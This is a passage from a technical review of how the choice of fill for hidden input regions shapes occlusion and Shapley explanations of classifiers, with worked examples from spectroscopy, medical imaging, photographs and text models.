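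SNR = 20 · log₁₀(S / √S) = 10 · log₁₀ S

Ranking the channels by signal-to-noise ratio therefore ranks them by brightness. The threshold of 20 decibels corresponds to 100 photons. The dimmest channel, at 8.76 decibels, collects about 7.5 photons, and the brightest, at 49.01 decibels, about 80,000.

Brightness could produce the correlation in two ways. First, a dim channel contains little reliable information, so a network can ignore it with little loss of accuracy. Second, the researchers gave the network raw sensor values without rescaling the channels. Readings in a dim channel can't be far from their average, so replacing them with the average barely changes the input. A linear score changes in proportion to the difference between the reading and its replacement. If two channels have the same weight, and typical readings are 1,000 units from the average in one and 10 in the other, the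 first will appear 100 times as important.

The correlation therefore doesn't show how much of a channel's importance comes from the information in it. Retraining the network with every channel scaled to the same spread would test whether the ranking stays the same. The correlation also doesn't show that the network recognises tissue by its noise. The evidence is clearest for the ultraviolet channels, where the sensors could hardly detect the light. Occluding these channels made no difference, probably because they were nearly empty already.

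Removing some of the high-ratio channels improved the classification of fat and of the parotid, a salivary gland. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because all the test images came from one body.

### Black inside a brain scan

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), air gives almost no signal, so the space around the head is black. Inside the brain, black can mean fluid, which is dark on T1-weighted scans, a common type of MRI. Uzunova (2021) points out in *Generative Deep Learning Models for the Automatic Analysis and Synthesis* that a lesion replaced with zeros still looks much like a lesion. The classifier may therefore still label the scan "diseased", which would make the lesion seem irrelevant.

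Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, argued that "deletion" has no defined meaning in a medical image, so they replaced diseased tissue with a healthy-looking version from a generative model. Uzunova's later thesis compares this replacement with other fills by scoring how well each explanation overlaps the outline of the disease, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

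| What the explanation should find | Generated healthy tissue | Constant grey | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain lesions | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Fluid within the retina | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Fluid beneath the retina | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Detachment of the pigment layer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that constant fills performed worst in this line of work and that no method gave satisfactory explanations. But in the thesis, blur did worse than grey for fluid beneath the retina. Medical images are often blurred and noisy already, and blurring a large, even area changes little. The scores also assume that the classifier uses the diseased area, which isn't always true.

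Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice when they extended ReX to three-dimensional scans. In *3D ReX*, they write that what counts as a "meaningful" occlusion is open to debate and often depends on the data, the task and the model. They cite Uzunova and colleagues' objection to simple fills, but also a study of brain tumours in which ReX's explanations, with zeros as the fill, agreed well with a human's outline.

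Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried three fills for the perturbed parts of brain scans, using a network that distinguished stroke patients from healthy people with 97% accuracy. The mean intensity of the patients' scans gave no interpretable explanation. Zeros gave explanations that overlapped the lesion, while patches from a healthy scan gave explanations in a different part of the brain. They suggest that the healthy patches revealed a more complex set of regions behind the network's decisions. They present this as a small trial that needs confirming on more data, and they report no overlap scores.

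They also say that their zero does not generally correspond to black, because they insert it after preprocessing. For this network it probably did, because they had removed the skull from each scan and scaled the values from 0 to 1, which presumably left the empty space around the brain at 0. The network had therefore seen many zeros around the brain, but not inside it.

The healthy patches may also have pointed away from the lesion because the two groups' scans came from different collections, ATLAS for the stroke patients and IXI for the healthy people. The researchers aligned both to the same template to reduce differences in position, but the scanners could still differ in noise or contrast. If the healthy patches came from IXI, they introduced these scanner differences along with healthy tissue. To preserve the "stroke" classification, the search would then have to retain whatever looked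 most like ATLAS, which might not be the lesion. Using patches of undamaged tissue from other ATLAS scans would distinguish between the two explanations.

Uzunova showed that this can happen by training a network to separate healthy from diseased retinas, deliberately taking the two groups from different studies. The network classified every test image correctly. But nearly every explanation method highlighted the background instead of the retina, because the healthy images had noisier backgrounds and the network had learned to recognise the study.

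### When a flat line or an empty patch is an event

In some data, the absence of a signal is an important observation. A flat line on an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can mean that the heart has stopped or that an electrode has come off. Even carefully replacing part of the recording can create a false event. At 60 beats a minute, the beats are one second apart. If we replace one beat with a line that joins the quiet stretches on either side, and add realistic noise, every part of the filled region looks normal, but there is now a two-second gap between beats, which a cardiologist might read as a skipped beat.

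Empty sky can matter in a similar way. In *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning*, Wilde, Serjeant and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones into arcs and rings. They then masked each image one small square at a time. In images without a lens, masking some faint patches around the centre slightly lowered the score for "lens". These patches formed a broken ring about 10 arcseconds across, roughly the size of many rings in the training images. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the network may look for a ring in the noise when it can't find a clear one. A smooth fill would remove that noise and change the score, even though the patch contained only sky.

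They also found that a network can learn an instrument's signature even when people can't see it. A telescope spreads each point of light into a small pattern, the point spread function, which had roughly threefold symmetry in these simulated images. The training set had too few images without lenses, so the researchers added rotated copies. Only those copies had the pattern at a different angle, and the networks reached accuracies above 90% by learning that difference, which the researchers couldn't see by eye. They then dropped the rotated copies and gave the rarer class more weight in training instead.

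### How to build a fill from blank measurements

These cases suggest building a fill from the instrument's own data. For Raman spectra, the first step is to record blanks with the same instrument and exposure time. In the oesophageal study, Blake and colleagues recorded each lens's signal by focusing on a bare steel slide. A blank slide has no tissue fluorescence, though, so its spectrum can't simply replace the hidden region. It provides the instrument's part of the fill, and interpolation provides the rest:

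1. Divide the visible readings on either side of the gap by the response curve r and subtract the lens signal o.
2. Draw a line between the results.
3. Add o back at every point and multiply by r.
4. Add noise and cap the values at the ceiling C.

Suppose both ends of a gap read 200 counts, the lens contributes 10 at each end and 25 in the middle, and r is 1 throughout. Ordinary interpolation gives 200 in the middle. The corrected fill gives 190 + 25 = 215, which is what the instrument would record if the peak were absent and the tissue's background were level.

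The noise should match the instrument in strength and in how neighbouring errors relate. Subtracting two measurements of the same blank cancels everything fixed and leaves only noise, whose standard deviation is √2 times that of a single measurement. Repeating this with brighter reference samples shows how the noise grows with the signal. If neighbouring errors have a correlation ρ, one simple recipe for the noise is

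εₜ = ρ · εₜ₋₁ + σ · √(1 − ρ²) · zₜ

where zₜ is a fresh random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.6, each error is 60% of the previous one plus a new random part with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation matters because such errors cancel out more slowly. The average of 81 readings would vary by about 2.2 counts, against 1.1 for independent noise of the same strength.

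It's usually best to insert the fill before the normal preprocessing, so that any smoothing affects the fill and the real data alike. But rescaling can then change the readings that weren't replaced. In the five readings from the table of zeros, replacing the peak of 310 with 140 lowers the mean from 160 to 126 and the standard deviation from 77 to 19. After rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the untouched reading of 150 moves from −0.13 to 1.29. The classifier might respond to this change and not to the missing peak. Keeping the original mean and standard deviation prevents this, but both numbers depend on the hidden peak, so the rescaled data still contain a little information about it. The effect is smaller in a spectrum with a thousand readings. If it still changes the result, one can report both versions.

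### How to check the fill

A good first check is to apply the fill to a stretch of real spectrum that has no peaks. The classifier's output should hardly change. Any consistent change comes from the fill, because there was no feature to remove.

For a stricter check, a second classifier can be trained to tell real featureless regions from filled ones, given some of the visible data on either side of each. The real regions should come from the same part of the spectrum as the filled ones, or the second classifier could separate them by position alone. The test data should come from patients who weren't in the training data. If the second classifier is right about half the time, it has found no difference. With 400 test regions, half of them real, guessing gives an accuracy between 45% and 55% in about 95% of trials.

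A score near 50% could also mean that the second classifier is too weak. One can check this with an obviously faulty fill, such as a line without noise, which the classifier should detect easily. It should also be at least as capable as the classifier under study. A fill that a sufficiently strong classifier cannot detect is realistic for that instrument, but not necessarily neutral.

Some data have no suitable blank. For a scan of a living brain, the nearest equivalent is undamaged tissue recorded by the same scanner. For an electrocardiogram, the comparison should cover several beats, or the second classifier won't detect the pause.

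### Did the output change because of the sample or the instrument?

Suppose two hospitals supply the data for a cancer classifier, and most of the cancer samples come from the one whose spectrometer adds a faint ripple. The classifier may learn to associate the ripple with cancer. A generic fill, such as a straight line with independent noise, removes both the peak and the ripple from the masked region. If the predicted probability of cancer then falls, the explanation will attribute the drop to the peak, even if removing the ripple caused it.

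Comparing two fills can separate these effects. Say the original spectrum gets a probability of 0.90, a generic fill lowers it to 0.40, and a fill with the hospital's own ripple gives 0.85. Removing the peak while keeping the ripple lowers the probability by only 0.05. The other 0.45 comes from losing the ripple or from some other unusual feature of the generic fill. A fill with the second hospital's signature can help distinguish the two. If it also gives about 0.40, the classifier is probably relying on the instrument.

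Comparing blanks is a more direct test. If blank spectra from the first hospital consistently get a higher probability of cancer than blanks from the second, the difference can't come from tissue, because blanks contain none. But a classifier trained only on tissue may give unpredictable outputs for a bare slide, so the test is worth repeating with one tissue sample measured on both machines.

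## Should the hidden region be sampled or generated from data?

Even a fill built from an instrument's own blanks is a single guess at what the hidden region held. The alternative is to fill the region with many values it could have held, run the classifier on each version, and average the outputs. Researchers disagree about whether those values should depend on the visible part of the input.

### Two ways to draw the hidden values

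Let x_S be the values of the visible features and X_H the hidden features. Marginal sampling draws the hidden values from their overall distribution, whatever the visible part looks like:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ], with X_H drawn from p(X_H)

Conditional sampling draws only values that fit the visible part:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ], with X_H drawn from p(X_H | X_S = x_S)

For a table of data, marginal sampling copies the hidden values from randomly chosen rows, while conditional sampling copies them only from rows that match the visible values.

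Suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns. The first records whether a person is over 60, and the second records whether they were born more than 60 years ago. The columns always agree, and half the people are over 60. If we hide the second column for someone over 60, marginal sampling fills it with "no" half the time, which creates a person over 60 who was born less than 60 years ago. Conditional sampling always fills it with "yes".

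### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The impossible person looks like a good reason to prefer conditional sampling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a pair of features like this one to argue the opposite. Let the classifier be f = x₁, so it never looks at the date of birth. For a person with both features equal to 1, the average outputs are:

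| Visible features | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional sampling, revealing the date of birth first raises the output by 0.5, because it determines the person's age. Revealing it second adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The age column also gets 0.25, so the two columns get equal credit even though the classifier uses age and ignores date of birth. Marginal sampling gives 0.5 to age and 0 to date of birth.

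Sliding-window occlusion does even worse with conditional sampling. Each column can be inferred from the other, so hiding either one leaves the output at 1, and both get an attribution of zero.

Janzing and colleagues argue from causation. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the program. A real person's age must match their date of birth, but a program accepts any combination of the two, and its inputs cause its output. To explain the output, one should therefore set some inputs by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Setting an input by hand breaks its link with the other inputs, so the hidden ones should be drawn from their overall distribution (marginal sampling).

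They also tested both methods on linear models fitted to smartphone motion data. Marginal sampling came closer to the correct attribution, which they took to be the feature's weight times its distance from the feature's average. But for a linear model, marginal sampling calculates exactly that, so conditional sampling could hardly have done better.

### What impossible inputs can hide

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) want explanations to use only realistic inputs. Training does not determine a network's output for an input describing an impossible person. Three classifiers for the same table show how much this matters. Each gives 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so their predictions are identical for every real person.

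| Classifier | Marginal values for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal values depend on how each formula treats inputs that describe no real person. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a more general version of this for functions defined on a grid. If the real data occupy only a small part of the possible inputs, changing the function elsewhere can produce any desired marginal values.

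This makes it possible to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its answer when only recorded sex changed. The new network was just as accurate and agreed with the old one on more than 98.5% of the data. Marginal sampling gave sex a value of zero in the new network, but conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks.

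The new network does ignore the column for sex, as a supporter of marginal sampling could point out. But a regulator would probably care more that the network makes almost the same decisions as before, presumably by using other columns that reveal a person's sex.

Frye and colleagues ran another experiment, in which the correct answer was known without relying on either formula. They generated records with 20 features, all noisy readings of one shared value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of records, the first five readings came from the opposite value, and a detector learned to identify these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore rank those five features highest. Marginal sampling failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional sampling failed far less often. Marginal sampling mixes readings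 from "0" records with readings from "1" records, which creates new outliers.

### Removal as a general account

Covert and colleagues fit both kinds of sampling into a general account of explanation by removal, in which a method consists of three separate choices: how to remove features, which output to watch, and how to summarise the changes. Occlusion and RISE, for instance, can share the first two choices and differ only in the third. Because the choices are independent, one can change the fill in almost any method and keep the rest.

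They also prove that if a classifier estimates probabilities, conditional sampling is the only kind of removal that agrees with both the rules of probability and the real data. Other fills can be seen as approximations to it:

E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_H) ] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_H])

Replacing conditional sampling with marginal sampling assumes that the features are independent. Replacing marginal sampling with the average value also assumes that the model is linear. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent and neural networks aren't linear, so for photographs the average colour is a poor approximation to conditional sampling.

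If the classifier is also as accurate as the data allow, conditional sampling produces the true probability of the class given the visible features. The attributions then measure how much information each feature carries about the class. Covert and colleagues accept that this can make a feature the model doesn't use look important, and suggest methods like marginal sampling for people who want to know how the model calculates its answer.

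*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) divides the question in a similar way and tests it on a model of loan defaults. Changing the features that marginal sampling ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk much more than changing those that conditional sampling ranked highest. This is expected because changing a column that the model ignores can't alter its prediction. The lower predicted risk doesn't show that the applicant became more likely to repay.

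Practitioners haven't settled on one approach, and two papers from February 2026 differ on which is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described the marginal view as dominant and noted that the most common SHAP software uses it, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called the conditional version standard. The *shapr* software documentation (2025) warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. People may nevertheless find marginal values easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a version that samples every hidden feature separately, which creates even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal sampling.

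For a table with a few columns, either choice is defensible if researchers state it with their results. Marginal sampling is much harder to defend for images and spectra. In a photograph of a dog, it would fill the hidden region with pixels from the same place in a random photograph, perhaps of a bus, and the classifier's input would then contain both part of the bus and the edge of the patch.

### How an inpainter fills a gap

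Conditional sampling is difficult for images because no two photographs share exactly the same visible pixels, so there are no matching images from which to copy the hidden region. A model has to learn which pixel values usually occur together. Frye and colleagues tested two approaches on handwritten digits: a generative model that produces new values for the hidden pixels, and a second network that predicts the classifier's average output directly from the visible pixels. Measured against the classifier's output for the complete image, the mean squared error was 0.0448 for marginal sampling, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the direct prediction, although the direct-prediction network was trained to minimise exactly this error.

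For photographs, the usual generative model is an inpainter, a network that has practised completing real photographs with parts cut out. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built one into a method called FIDO. It searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident:

1. FIDO assigns every pixel a probability of staying visible, initially 0.5, and draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
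2. The inpainter completes each masked photograph from its visible pixels.
3. The classifier scores the completed photographs.
4. FIDO raises the probabilities of pixels that keep the score high, with a penalty for every pixel it keeps.
5. After 300 rounds, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, the final probabilities are the attributions.

Chang and colleagues ran this search with six fills and scored the results on two measures, both of which are better when lower. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the important pixels doesn't match a box people drew around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped each photograph to the important pixels and enlarged the crop. The score is lower when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it.

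| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the dataset | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Weaker generative model | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Stronger generative model | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The stronger generative model had the best score on the saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues expected something like this, because a few important pixels on a bird's head won't fill a box drawn around the whole bird. The average of nearby pixels, the closest of the six to interpolation, had the lowest localisation error. This is a modest result, since a box placed in the middle of every photograph scored 46.9% without using the classifier.

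Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, made a cleaner comparison by taking three existing methods and replacing only the fill with an inpainter's output. Localisation errors fell slightly, from 41.9% to 39.0% for a sliding grey patch, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.0% for a method that searches for the smallest region to blur. Drawing the box around the entire photograph gives an error of 39.7%, so even with inpainting the sliding patch was hardly better.

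Inpainting reduced missingness bias, although the resulting maps were only slightly better at finding objects. About 20.5% of LIME's greyed-out images had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) as their top class, similar to the mazes and crosswords that Jain and colleagues later found with black patches. After inpainting, the top classes were spread almost evenly. When a patch covered only the area outside the object, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average with grey and 0.04 with inpainting.

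### When the inpainter puts the object back

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled that region instead, it completed the freight car. The result looks natural, but it can't show how much the hidden part mattered, because the image still contains a whole freight car.

This is the right result for conditional sampling, because half a freight car makes the other half very likely, so seeing the other half adds little information. But it doesn't show what the classifier would do if that half were absent rather than unknown.

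Hiding the whole object works better. Agarwal and Nguyen masked the birds in 1,000 photographs along their outlines and checked how often a classifier still named the right species:

| Content of the bird's outline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The classifier's accuracy was lowest with noise, but that doesn't make noise the best fill, because it may have both removed the bird and interfered with the classifier's use of the scenery. With inpainting, the remaining 8.9% accuracy could reflect legitimate clues such as water or reeds.

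When given only the bird and asked for the background, the inpainter painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. A perfect conditional sampler wouldn't do this, so here the generator was at fault. FIDO's search often requires this kind of completion because it hides most of the photograph, so Agarwal and Nguyen preferred to search for the smallest region to remove. Chang and colleagues had chosen to hide most of the photograph because removing small regions left more stray marks in their maps. They acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits the quality of this kind of explanation.

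Generators have since improved a great deal. Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. These models still have some of the same problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint important patches as the classifier's second-choice class. The method has to leave out some fine-grained classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw properly. It also repaints at most half of the image, because with larger gaps the model often just adds another object.

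That is a deliberate push towards a particular class, so it is not neutral. But an ordinary inpainter can also add an object, and the classifier's response to the new object then becomes part of the attribution for the original one.

Inpainting is most useful when the hidden content has little to do with its surroundings. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) looks for backdoor triggers, patterns an attacker plants in the training data to make a classifier give a chosen answer. The method repaints one region at a time and checks whether the answer changes. A sticker on a road sign is hard to predict from the rest of the sign, so the inpainter is unlikely to reproduce it. For low-resolution images, the method uses simpler inpainting based on nearby pixels, because diffusion takes longer and adds little.

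### Replacing a word with other words

Text has the advantage that one can list the possible replacements. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide a word and ask BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, how likely every word in its vocabulary is in that position. They then average the classifier's output over these words:

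p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(y | x with word w in position i) · p(w | the other words)

The vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so they skip words with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

Kim and colleagues give the example of the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a meaningless padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, so the comma contributes 2.5 units when measured by the base-2 logarithm of the odds. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, a change of only 0.13 units. "Not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT assigns it a low probability in that position, so it has little effect on the average over replacements.

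Kim and colleagues compared the results with people's labels for individual words. Neutral words got an average attribution of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol. This suggests that using the symbol inflated the attributions of commas and other unimportant words, although a classifier could be using a word that people consider neutral.

Language models can also restore the evidence we hide. If we hide "great" in a cheerful review, the likely replacements include "good" and "wonderful", so the rating barely changes. A classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical is a harder case, because a language model tends to choose words that make the sentence correct, which would repair a mistake instead of just hiding it.

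McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found a related conflict when comparing five ways of rewriting a text to change a classifier's prediction. Large language models wrote the most natural versions but often failed to change the prediction. Older methods, which used the classifier's internals to choose substitute words, changed it more reliably. Harbecke, who also combines occlusion with a language model, found that a new theoretical requirement for explanations, which he considers reasonable, contradicts an established one, so no method can satisfy both.

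### Medical images with a different diagnosis

A counterfactual image is an image altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. Unlike a fill, it doesn't require anyone to choose a region in advance, because the generator can change any part of a scan. The difference between the original and altered scans is the explanation. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) applies this method to tuberculosis and brain tumours. *MedDiME* (2026) uses the classifier to steer a diffusion model towards the new class.

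Such images can reveal faults in a classifier. Xing, Rasal and colleagues used generated chest X-rays to detect and reduce shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a clue that happens to accompany the disease in its training data (*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, 2026).

But the generator may change things that the classifier doesn't use, simply because they usually accompany the new class. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that these methods explain one black box with another. They propose a method without a generator, which changes scans from "healthy" to "diseased":

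1. Before the search, ReX finds the pixels that are responsible for the classifier's answer in each diseased image of a reference set.
2. For a new image that the classifier calls healthy, the method looks up the most similar diseased image and the values of its responsible pixels.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, by default at the centre of the other image's responsible pixels. A doctor could choose a different place.
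4. It moves the pixels inside the rectangle step by step towards those values until the classifier answers "diseased". If that doesn't work, it tries a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues compared their method with a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce fake images and another to detect them. On 560 brain scans, the best version of their method changed the classifier's answer in 85% of cases while keeping the image fairly close to the original. On 277 photographs of skin lesions, it changed the answer in 67% of cases under a looser limit on distance from the original. The GAN also changed most of the answers for the brain scans, but its images were very different from the originals and unusually similar to each other, as if it had learned one standard picture of disease. When larger changes were allowed on the skin lesions, both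 the GAN and the diffusion model changed the answer more often than the new method.

The comparison favours a method designed to make small changes. A small change that alters the diagnosis may look nothing like a disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not imitate a tumour. The method also still depends partly on the choice of fill, because ReX needs one to find the responsible pixels, and a misleading fill could put the wrong pixels into the reference set.

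### One plain guess or many realistic ones

Interpolation also uses the visible part of the input, but only the edges of the gap. A conditional generator uses all of the visible input, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the earlier spectrum, the probability of class A is 0.947 with a peak at 720 cm⁻¹ and 0.095 without it. Suppose the same compound produces another peak at 1,300 cm⁻¹ that the classifier ignores, and that 98% of spectra with the 1,300 cm⁻¹ peak also have the one at 720 cm⁻¹.

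| Fill for the region around 720 | Average P(A) | Attribution of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line with noise | 0.095 | 0.852 |
| Accurate generator, peak in 98% of fills | 0.930 | 0.017 |
| Faulty generator, peak in 60% of fills | 0.606 | 0.341 |

The classifier relies entirely on the peak at 720, but the accurate generator makes that peak seem almost irrelevant because it can be inferred from the peak at 1,300. A chemist would have to hide both peaks to see the effect of the one at 720. The faulty generator is more worrying because each of its fills could look like a good spectrum. Its error is in how often it produces each kind of fill, which can't be detected by inspecting a single one.

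One can detect such a fault by hiding the region in spectra that weren't used to train the generator. If 200 of these spectra have a peak at 1,300, the generator should produce a peak at 720 in about 196 of them. With a fault like the one in the table, it would produce one in only about 120.

Averaging also takes more computation. In the original peak example, where the region is unknown and each draw gives either 0.947 or 0.095, it takes about 70 draws to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.05. Shapley values need such an average for every mask. Interpolation needs one run of the classifier per mask, or a few to average over the added noise.

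Interpolation needs no training data, and its mistakes, such as lines that start on the side of a peak, are easy to see on a graph. A generator can follow a curved background and reproduce an instrument's noise, but it has to learn these from many spectra, and medical studies often have few patients. If all the training spectra come from one hospital, the generator will also add that hospital's instrument signature to data from elsewhere.

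Training the generator only on examples without the feature can combine the two approaches. Uzunova and colleagues did this to replace diseased tissue with a healthy version. For spectra, the generator would be trained on stretches without peaks. Like interpolation, it would be meant to produce a plausible null region, but with more realistic background and noise. It would also be much less likely to put the peak back than a generator trained on all spectra.

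## Can the classifier be changed so that the fill matters less?

The fills so far had to suit a classifier that usually never saw them in training. Researchers can also keep a crude fill, such as black patches, and adjust the classifier. They have done this by training the classifier on masked inputs, changing how it processes the masked region, or correcting its outputs afterwards.

### Training on masked inputs

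Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained text classifiers with a method they call Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words, chosen at random. The copy had the same label as the original.

They argue that without such training, chance affects the explanations. Suppose a network learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and we explain a rating by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The network never saw that symbol during this training, so its output for the symbol depends on things like its random starting weights. One training run might give the symbol a positive probability of 0.3 and another 0.7. A word that both networks rate 0.9 then gets an attribution of 0.6 in the first run and 0.2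 in the second, even though both may have learned the same thing about the word.

In an experiment with BERT on pairs of sentences, Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 percentage points and nearly eliminated the differences between fills. The main exception was a 2.23-point gap between two fills when 80% of the words were hidden. By comparison, fills had differed by more than 10 points in ordinary BERT models trained on film reviews. Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

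The same approach works for images. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of each photograph's patches blacked out, masking changed its predictions much less often. Retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

A network trained this way learns the probability of each class given the visible part of the input. Conditional sampling estimates the same probability but needs a generator. However, the network must be able to distinguish the fill from real data. In the earlier example, a peak appears in 90% of class A spectra and 5% of class B spectra. Suppose we train on 100 spectra from each class plus a masked copy of each. If the fill is zeros, the network can learn that zeros mean "unknown" and output a class A probability of 0.5, while still outputting 0.095 for a real spectrum without a peak.

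A realistic fill is a poor choice for masked training. If the fill is a perfect null region, a masked spectrum looks the same as one that never had a peak. The training set then has 110 A spectra and 195 B spectra that look the same, so the network learns to give all of them a probability of 110/305, or 0.36, of being A. This is wrong for both kinds of spectrum, and it makes the network worse at classifying real spectra.

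### Is it still the same classifier?

Hase and colleagues themselves point out that when replacing part of the input changes a trained network's output, the replacement is clearly the cause. Asking what the network would have done if it had seen such inputs in training means asking about a different network. Balasubramanian and Feizi make the same objection to retraining and call the retrained network "only a surrogate". If a hospital uses one network and explains another, the explanation may not apply to its diagnoses.

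Hase and colleagues avoid this by training on masked inputs from the start and using the same network for the real task. This is a good solution for a new classifier, but it doesn't help with one that is already in use or available only through a company's online service.

The new network may also rely on different evidence. Training a network to classify texts from 5% of their words could lead it to learn many separate clues. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues removed between 5 and 50% of the passage, using their best search method to select the words. Confidence fell by an average of 73 points in ordinary BERT models and 48 points in those trained on masked text. They attribute such differences to the ordinary models' unfamiliarity with masked text, but the other models may also have learned more clues that they could still use after the selected words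 were removed.

Training doesn't remove the information in a mask's outline either. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches. It tolerated grey well but still seemed to use the mask's outline to recognise sunglasses and megaliths.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill, because the tokens for hidden patches can be deleted. Its attention layers let each remaining token use information from all the others, however many there are. A 224 by 224 image typically has 196 tokens, so hiding half of it means deleting 98. Jain and colleagues relied on this in their comparison with ResNet-50. LIME then gives the same explanation whatever fill colour the user chooses, because the network never receives the fill.

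The input is still unusual, since the network normally trains on complete sets of tokens. The remaining tokens also carry their positions, which could reveal the shape of the gap. But when Jain and colleagues retrained the transformer with half the tokens missing, its behaviour on ImageNet photographs hardly changed, which suggests it already handled gaps well.

### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

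A convolutional network needs a complete grid, so Balasubramanian and Feizi developed "layer masking", which tracks the masked region through the network. This is the modified network from their tests with black and grey patches. At each convolution it does the following:

1. It fills a narrow strip just inside the masked region with averages of the neighbouring visible values. The strip is as wide as the filter.
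2. It runs the filter over the grid.
3. It keeps the result wherever the filter's window contained at least one visible value and discards the rest.

Near its end, the network averages each feature over only the visible positions instead of the whole image. ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly with half the patches hidden.

Most of this benefit came from filling the strip with neighbouring averages. Averaged over several ways of dividing and masking the image, accuracy was 0.440 with grey patches, 0.450 with layer masking and zeros in the strip, and 0.560 with layer masking and neighbouring averages in the strip. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that zeros create an abrupt edge that activates edge-detecting filters. So layer masking still needs a fill, and the one that worked well is a simple form of interpolation.

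LIME's scores also matched the outline of the main object better with layer masking. For square patches, the similarity rose from 0.078 with a grey fill to 0.250 with layer masking, where 1 is a perfect match. This is an improvement only if the network relies on the object.

### Switching off part of the network

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, propose switching off the parts of the network that correspond to the masked region. Their version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, takes an image and a mask. For each position in a layer's output, it calculates the share of the filter's window that is visible:

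Φ = visible positions in the window / all positions in the window

If Φ is no higher than a threshold τ, ConvAD sets the output at that position to zero. For example, a 3 by 3 window with three visible positions has Φ = 1/3, so ConvAD keeps the output if τ is 0 and sets it to zero if τ is 0.5. ConvAD then uses the updated mask for the next layer.

This needs no training. Chanchal and colleagues prove that when nothing is masked, the output is identical to the original network's, which layer masking doesn't guarantee.

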